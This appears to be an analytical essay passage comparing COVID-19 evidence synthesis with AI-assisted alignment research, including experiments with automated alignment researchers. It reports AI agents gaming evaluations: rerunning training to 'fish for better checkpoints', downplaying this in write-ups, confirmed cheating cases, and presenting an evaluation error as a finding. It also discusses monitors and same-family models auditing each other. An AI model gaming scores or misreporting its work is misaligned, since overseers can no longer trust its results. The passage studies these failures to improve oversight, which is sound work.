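The shortage of informative trials lasted well into the pandemic. *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), by Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration, examined the design of registered trials. Only about 5% of the trial arms (groups of patients each assigned to one treatment) were in trials that were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer.

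Randomised trials were often tiny as well. The 251 that Kapp and colleagues found had a median of 101 participants. Take a trial with 50 patients in each group and a disease that kills a quarter of them. The margin of error on the difference in deaths is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{50}} = 0.17,$$

or 17 percentage points either way. Few drugs for any disease have an effect that large. Many of the trials were also poorly reported. Investigators had registered only 56% of them before recruitment began, and only 14% of the reports described harms adequately. Where Kapp and colleagues could compare the main outcome in the registry with the one in the report, the two were inconsistent in 49% of trials, and few of those reports disclosed the change. Journal peer review made little difference to most of this.

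Too few trials were as large as RECOVERY, which enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020 and announced its result for dexamethasone on 16 June, less than 13 weeks later. Of the patients assigned to the drug, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. A trial of 101 people, the typical size, would probably have been too small to detect even that 12-point difference.

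No search engine could have found this result in May, and the older literature, if anything, suggested the opposite. In March 2020 the World Health Organization advised doctors not to give corticosteroids routinely for viral pneumonia outside trials. Synthesising the same studies faster would have led to the same advice sooner.

RECOVERY was quick because of how it was designed and run, which had little to do with reading papers. It tested several drugs at once against shared usual care, the kind of design CESAR borrows. It required little work from busy hospital staff and ran in well over a hundred hospitals. Britain's chief medical officers urged those hospitals to enrol patients in a few national trials and not to try unproven drugs outside them. Elsewhere, many hospitals started small trials of their own.

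Reviewers also duplicated each other's work. McDonald, Turner and colleagues (2022) found that most published systematic reviews of remdesivir for COVID-19 were redundant and out of date. A tool that halves the labour of a review saves no labour overall if twice as many teams then review the same few trials. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues warn in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* that AI is already adding to this waste.

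Sarkar proposes a different use of AI, which is to help build collections of studies that review teams can share. At present, one team may review malaria treatments for children while another reviews them for adults, and both screen and extract data from many of the same studies. Both could instead use one collection of all malaria treatment studies, checked by people. The COVID-NMA team's reliance on L·OVE and the Cochrane register suggests that reviewers would use such a collection.

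### What good synthesis contributed

Synthesis still mattered even though trials were the bottleneck, because small trials can be informative together. Seventy trials of 101 patients each have about 7,000 participants in total, more than the dexamethasone comparison in RECOVERY. But trials can only be pooled if they test similar treatments in similar patients. Of the 251 reports, 52 were about antibiotics, antimalarials and antiparasitic drugs, and only 11 were about corticosteroids.

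A living map of trials can show this kind of imbalance while there is still time to correct it. COVID-NMA mapped trials as well as pooling their results. By April 2021, investigators had registered about 2,900 randomised trials on COVID-19. A funder can use such a map to see that a proposed trial repeats dozens of others, or that nobody is testing a promising drug. It is much less clear whether funders acted on these maps. Preventing the hundredth small trial requires someone who can refuse it money or approval, and in most countries nobody seems to have had both the information and the authority to do so.

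Synthesis did influence treatment. After RECOVERY's announcement, several other corticosteroid trials stopped recruiting early and had too few patients to be conclusive alone. A World Health Organization working group pooled seven trials in critically ill patients, including RECOVERY. Of the 678 patients given corticosteroids, 222 had died, compared with 425 of the 1,025 who weren't given them. This was good evidence that the benefit wasn't limited to one drug or one country. The WHO recommended corticosteroids for severe and critical COVID-19 on 2 September 2020, the day the analysis came out. Text mining played little part in this synthesis, perhaps the most influential of the year, because the working group got its data from the trials' investigators.

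The WHO kept updating that guideline and later added a strong recommendation for baricitinib. It also avoided a serious mistake in March 2021, when several meta-analyses were reporting that ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. The panel judged the evidence to be of very low certainty and recommended the drug only within clinical trials. Research Square did not withdraw the Elgazzar preprint until July.

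## What carries over to AI-assisted alignment research

In April 2020, doctors had to choose treatments before the evidence was available. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend and on checking that they do, are often in a similar position. AI companies release new models every few months, and someone has to use studies of mostly earlier models to judge whether each new one is safe. Researchers now hand AI agents a large part of the work, from reading the literature to running experiments and writing them up. Some of what went wrong in COVID-19 research could go wrong here too, though the fields differ in important ways.

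### A literature of preprints, laboratory reports and posts

Journals matter less in alignment research than in medicine. Researchers post preprints, some of which later go through peer review at a machine-learning conference. AI companies publish findings on their own websites, and much of the theoretical argument takes place on forums such as LessWrong. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs the *Alignment Science Blog*. One post describes a way to get a model to report behaviours it picked up in training. Another reports that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. Such posts can be long and technical, but the company decides which results to publish, and no outside referee has to approve them.

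The same work often appears in several places. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith posted one 2025 essay on Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic described an experiment from April 2026 both on a page for general readers and in a technical post with a different title. Software could match the copies of the essay by title. It would probably count the experiment twice, as CORD-19 did with a preprint and its journal article.

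Findings about language models also go out of date quickly. A dexamethasone trial from 2020 is still informative because patients have not changed much since, but a finding about one language model may not hold for its successor, and within a year few people may still use the original model.

Several groups try to keep syntheses of this literature up to date. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its first full edition in January 2025. Its writers soon decided that a yearly report was too slow for the field, so they published interim updates that October and November. The second full edition followed in February 2026. Another team has surveyed technical AI safety research late each year since 2023, sorting papers and posts by research agenda. The team calls its survey a "shallow review", and it catalogues studies more than it appraises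 them.

The interim updates resemble a living review in their timing, but neither effort follows a systematic review's protocol for searching, screening and rating the risk of bias. As a result, nobody knows what share of the eligible studies they find. Pooling results would be difficult even with such a protocol. Two trials of a steroid can both count deaths within 28 days, but two studies of deception in language models may use different models, tests and definitions of a lie.

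### The proposal to automate the research

The main argument for automating alignment research is that safety work done at human speed will fall behind if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives this as its reason for trying. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, add that there are already far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them.

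*Alignment is not solved* makes the more ambitious argument that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligent system, an AI researcher of human ability could too, and that such a researcher is now close. It reports that during 2025 Claude took over almost all research coding, most transcript reading, and standard jobs such as running evaluations.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says there is a real chance of success but many ways to fail. One of his main concerns is how to evaluate the work. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. In his strategy, AI would do a great deal of this checkable work first, and the results would help people automate the rest safely. The rest includes arguments about how a system much more capable than any today would behave, which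 may be impossible to test by experiment.

A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that this may not close the gap. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by fairly objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from a serious alignment failure. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

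*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan that many people find reassuring, in which developers build agents that can do empirical alignment work, then confirm that the agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that honest agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, because alignment research includes many tasks without clear criteria for success, and people may not notice the agents' mistakes on these tasks.

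*Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes could make people complacent, and they already aren't very good at catching errors in what models write. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the important work people can turn into problems with checkable answers. Optimists can point to successful experiments on problems that already have such answers.

### Two experiments with automated researchers

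The April 2026 experiment was about training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels. A strong model that reaches 70% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

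Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four methods from earlier research and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6, with a shared forum and a server that scored their attempts, reached 97% after five more days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The strong model in this test had four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards. The score on small models was nearly perfect, but The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

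Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

Work on a failure began with a literature review, in which four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks,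 and the agent tried again.

For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the distance to perfection that the method closed. The total is the geometric mean of these shares:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad \text{total} = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\right)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easy ones.

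The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in Petri, an automated audit in which one model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods, with up to eight hours for each, and the agents beat the best of these on all seven failures the researchers had tackled. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. On deception, the best of the agents' roughly 150 attempts closed 85% of the gap, whereas six human proposals closed 20% on average, so the figures compare a best result with an average. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct,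 and see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by writing training data, but it could not write new training methods. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising against the same audit that measured the gap, so the 65% may partly reflect practice on that audit.

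### A cost that the summary left out

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, so Anthropic's shorter account reports that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. But the technical appendix shows that scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions exactly, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

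The methods passed because the check was lenient. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 test prompts, each interval extends about six points either way, so a method would fail only if it caused a drop of at least roughly 11 to 13 points. The appendix includes this caveat and describes the check as a way to rule out a collapse.

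Each drop could be chance, but all ten went the same way. If the methods had no effect on instruction-following, and a rise was as likely as a fall each time, the probability of ten falls would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

The ten results aren't fully independent, because some share a model and all use the same prompts, so this overstates the evidence somewhat. The methods still probably had a real downside. A meta-analysis can detect this kind of effect, which is too small to establish in any one study but clear when the studies are combined. A reader or a language model with only the shorter account would conclude that there was no downside.

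### Tests of less tidy research

Agents do less well when the task requires a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, an independent research group, tested whether models could match the gains from a recent machine-learning paper they had never seen. That paper introduced a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

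Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

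This fits the August experiment. The agents there mostly refined published methods, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used one known technique. When Chen and colleagues made two agents propose only methods that a model judged novel, results in the Petri audit were much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, such as drafting short research reports and designing experiments. The models had about as much background as a new employee and no human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

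In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

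The leading Claude model's score rose 17 points within weeks, but 11 tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and most of them had nothing to do with alignment. The tests are most useful here for the kinds of mistake they found, because synthesising alignment research also requires picking out the key findings and preferring the better work.

### Scarce expert judgments

In TREC-COVID, language models overtook an old keyword system once they could learn from people's relevance judgments. AI-assisted alignment research also depends on human judgment, at least in part. The August experiment worked because ten failures already had benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. That small amount of expert time allowed them to score 1,601 methods automatically.

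Where no benchmark exists, an expert has to judge each result. Epoch graded its work tasks by hand, and Owen and Bye had to check every submission. Existing benchmarks can also be flawed. Of eight that Epoch reviewed in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge four. These weren't a random sample, so the proportions may not apply to alignment benchmarks, but those need the same checks.

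### Drift

Cochrane's classifier missed some studies of virus variants because its training data contained nothing like them. Alignment research has a worse version of this problem because the systems it studies change as well as the vocabulary. The clearest evidence is the April result, in which a method did well on small models but its gains disappeared in production.

The August methods carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, so drift isn't inevitable. But the original models had only two to seven billion parameters, and even the larger ones were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after the extensive further training on other tasks that commercial models normally get.

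Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, so researchers need harder ones. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the model initially scored below 90% on it, because otherwise there was too little left to improve. A new kind of failure may have no benchmark at all, in which case an automated researcher would have nothing to optimise against.

### Unreliable inputs

None of these experiments shows that alignment research has an equivalent of the fabricated ivermectin trial, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the alignment literature is unsound. There is good evidence of a milder problem: automated researchers report chance results as real ones. Besides the repeated runs that Owen and Bye found, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 cases. Of those 39, 26 involved rerunning the same model to try to get a better score.

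Repeating a run raises the best score because scores vary by chance. Suppose a method has no effect and its measured score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten runs will on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high, or nearly 5 points, and the best of 150 will be about 2.6 too high, or 8 points. A reader who sees only the best run can't tell whether its score reflects chance or a real improvement.

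Other errors are unintentional. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Extracting that finding accurately would only have passed the error on, as with the ivermectin trial.

### Relevance mistaken for truth

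TREC-COVID's assessors marked a paper as relevant if it answered the question, whether or not the answer was right. The literature survey in the August experiment had the same gap. A published example entry gives the method, its relevance ("high"), the idea behind it, a recipe for reproducing it and the source, but has no field for how well the original study was done. An agent that read the survey could learn how to reproduce a method without learning whether to trust its results.

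Unlike COVID-19 reviewers, the agents in the experiment could try the methods, and the ones that didn't work fell down the leaderboard. So the parallel holds for the survey but much less for the project as a whole. It is stronger for claims that no quick experiment can test, such as whether a training method would stop a much more capable system from deceiving people.

A benchmark score can also be ambiguous. A model that stops giving deceptive answers on a benchmark may have become more honest, or may only have learned to answer that type of question. Chen and colleagues guard against this with several benchmarks per failure, the hidden benchmark and the open-ended audit. When they optimised on one benchmark alone, the improvement didn't generalise.

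### The bottleneck in primary evidence

Research on COVID-19 treatments was limited more by a shortage of good trials than by a shortage of people to read about them. Whether this holds for alignment depends on the question. If the problem already has a benchmark and the model is small, experiments are plentiful, and Wen and colleagues may well be right that researchers' time is the main limit.

Faster synthesis wouldn't supply the test sessions needed to rule out rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model does something dangerous in no more than one in 10,000 long work sessions, a tester would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure. If each session takes a day, this is 82 years of running time for one copy of the model, or a month for about 1,000 copies. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work over several days, and that alignment could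 then improve more slowly than capability.

### What is easier than in 2020

Current models are far more capable than those of 2020. CAiRE-COVID joined short summaries end to end, while the agents in the August experiment read a body of research, chose methods from it, wrote working code and improved on their first results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150.

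AI experiments are also much easier to repeat than clinical trials. A sceptic can retrain a small model in half an hour, far less time than it would take to rerun the 600-patient ivermectin trial, and Anthropic has released the software for its August experiment. Outsiders can't check everything this way, though. The most practically important result, for example, came from the early version of Opus 4.8, which is available only within the company.

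Formal proofs can be checked without repeating the work that produced them. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. This supports Carlsmith's optimism about formal work. However, people still have to judge whether the assumptions describe a real neural network, and a valid proof about an oversimplified model could falsely reassure them.

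### What is harder

RECOVERY measured deaths within 28 days, the outcome doctors and patients cared about. Alignment researchers care most about systems that don't exist yet. They can test today's models and argue that the results will carry over, but that is closer to testing a drug on cells in a laboratory than on patients. Ivermectin inhibited the virus in cells, but a large trial eventually found no meaningful benefit in patients. With AI, the equivalent evidence might arrive only after people depend on the system.

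The model that does the research may also resemble the one under study. In the August experiment, Claude models surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the Petri audits. The results don't depend entirely on one family of models, because people had validated the benchmarks and simple rules scored some of them. But if Claude models share a weakness, several layers of checking could miss the same problem.

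Two studies offer some evidence for this concern. In the screening study by Figalová and colleagues, two runs of GPT-5.4 mostly missed the same papers. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better human work. Neither result shows that Claude models overlook each other's alignment failures, which would need a direct test.

Agents can also share a blind spot because they read the same papers. In the August experiment, they tended to converge on whichever method dominated the literature. Chen and colleagues found that broader exploration did not correlate with better scores, so this convergence seems harmless when the dominant method is good. If that method rested on a mistake, agreement among five agents would give no more assurance than the result of one.

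### Practices worth adopting

Some practices from evidence synthesis already have support in alignment research. Others have worked elsewhere, and their value here is only an inference:

| Practice | Evidence from other fields | Status in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Record the exact version of every model, benchmark and document | TREC-COVID needed this to keep its scores correct | Inferred |
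| Track corrections and retractions | Consensus cited 5 retracted papers instead of 18 after adding retraction data | Inferred; there seems to be no shared database |
| Release raw data, including failed and repeated runs | The data file exposed the ivermectin trial | Tested on a small scale; Epoch found the repeated runs by checking submissions and transcripts |
| Have people check a random sample of what software rejects or passes | Cochrane measured its classifier's recall on records that people had screened | Inferred |
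| Test on material that the system has not seen | Some screening studies used reviews that models could not have memorised | Tested; the August methods passed on hidden benchmarks |
| Maintain a shared survey of earlier work | The COVID-NMA team relied on shared registers | Weak evidence from one experiment |
| Use people or an unrelated model to check results | A person and a model together missed fewer studies than two runs of one model | Inferred |

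The evidence for a shared survey comes from experiments on sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. Removing the forum where agents shared results reduced the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two baselines, 29.4% and 23.3%, already differ by six points, so chance could account for much of either drop. Repeating each run a few times would be an inexpensive way to find out.

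A register for alignment research could borrow Cochrane's rule of one entry per study. The entry would link the preprint, the blog post and any later correction, and list the exact models tested. When a company withdrew a model or someone found an error in a benchmark, a program could flag every finding that depended on that model or benchmark. Authors can often edit a web post without notice, so the register should also keep dated copies.

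Raw data should include every run, because the winning run alone doesn't show how many others there were. In the August experiment, each agent had to finalise the description of its method in a short paper before it saw the score, so it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. This works like a review protocol, and human researchers could do it just as easily.

The search for cheating shows why people should audit samples. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every flagged case in full, which guards against false alarms but can't show how much the search missed. If people read a random 300 of the 1,562 remaining cases and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 1,562, or 16 cases, involved cheating. The search might still have found only 39 of 55 cheating cases, a recall of 71%, so a clean sample of 300 would be useful but would not justify claiming that the search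 caught nearly everything.

Tests on unseen material don't stay valid for long. While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, new models came out that had probably trained on the paper whose technique the models were supposed to rediscover. GPT-6 Astra searched the code it was given for the technique's abbreviation and then got the best score with a partial copy of the technique. Testers should therefore record when each model's training data ends.

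Each new model release lets researchers test whether published findings about earlier models still hold. Before the release, a review team could list 20 of these findings and predict which will hold for the new model, then rerun the experiments once it is out. If 14 of the 20 held, the estimated replication rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. That estimate is imprecise, but the team could add 20 more findings with each release. It would gradually learn which kinds of finding last, and therefore how far to trust older studies when someone has to judge the next model quickly.
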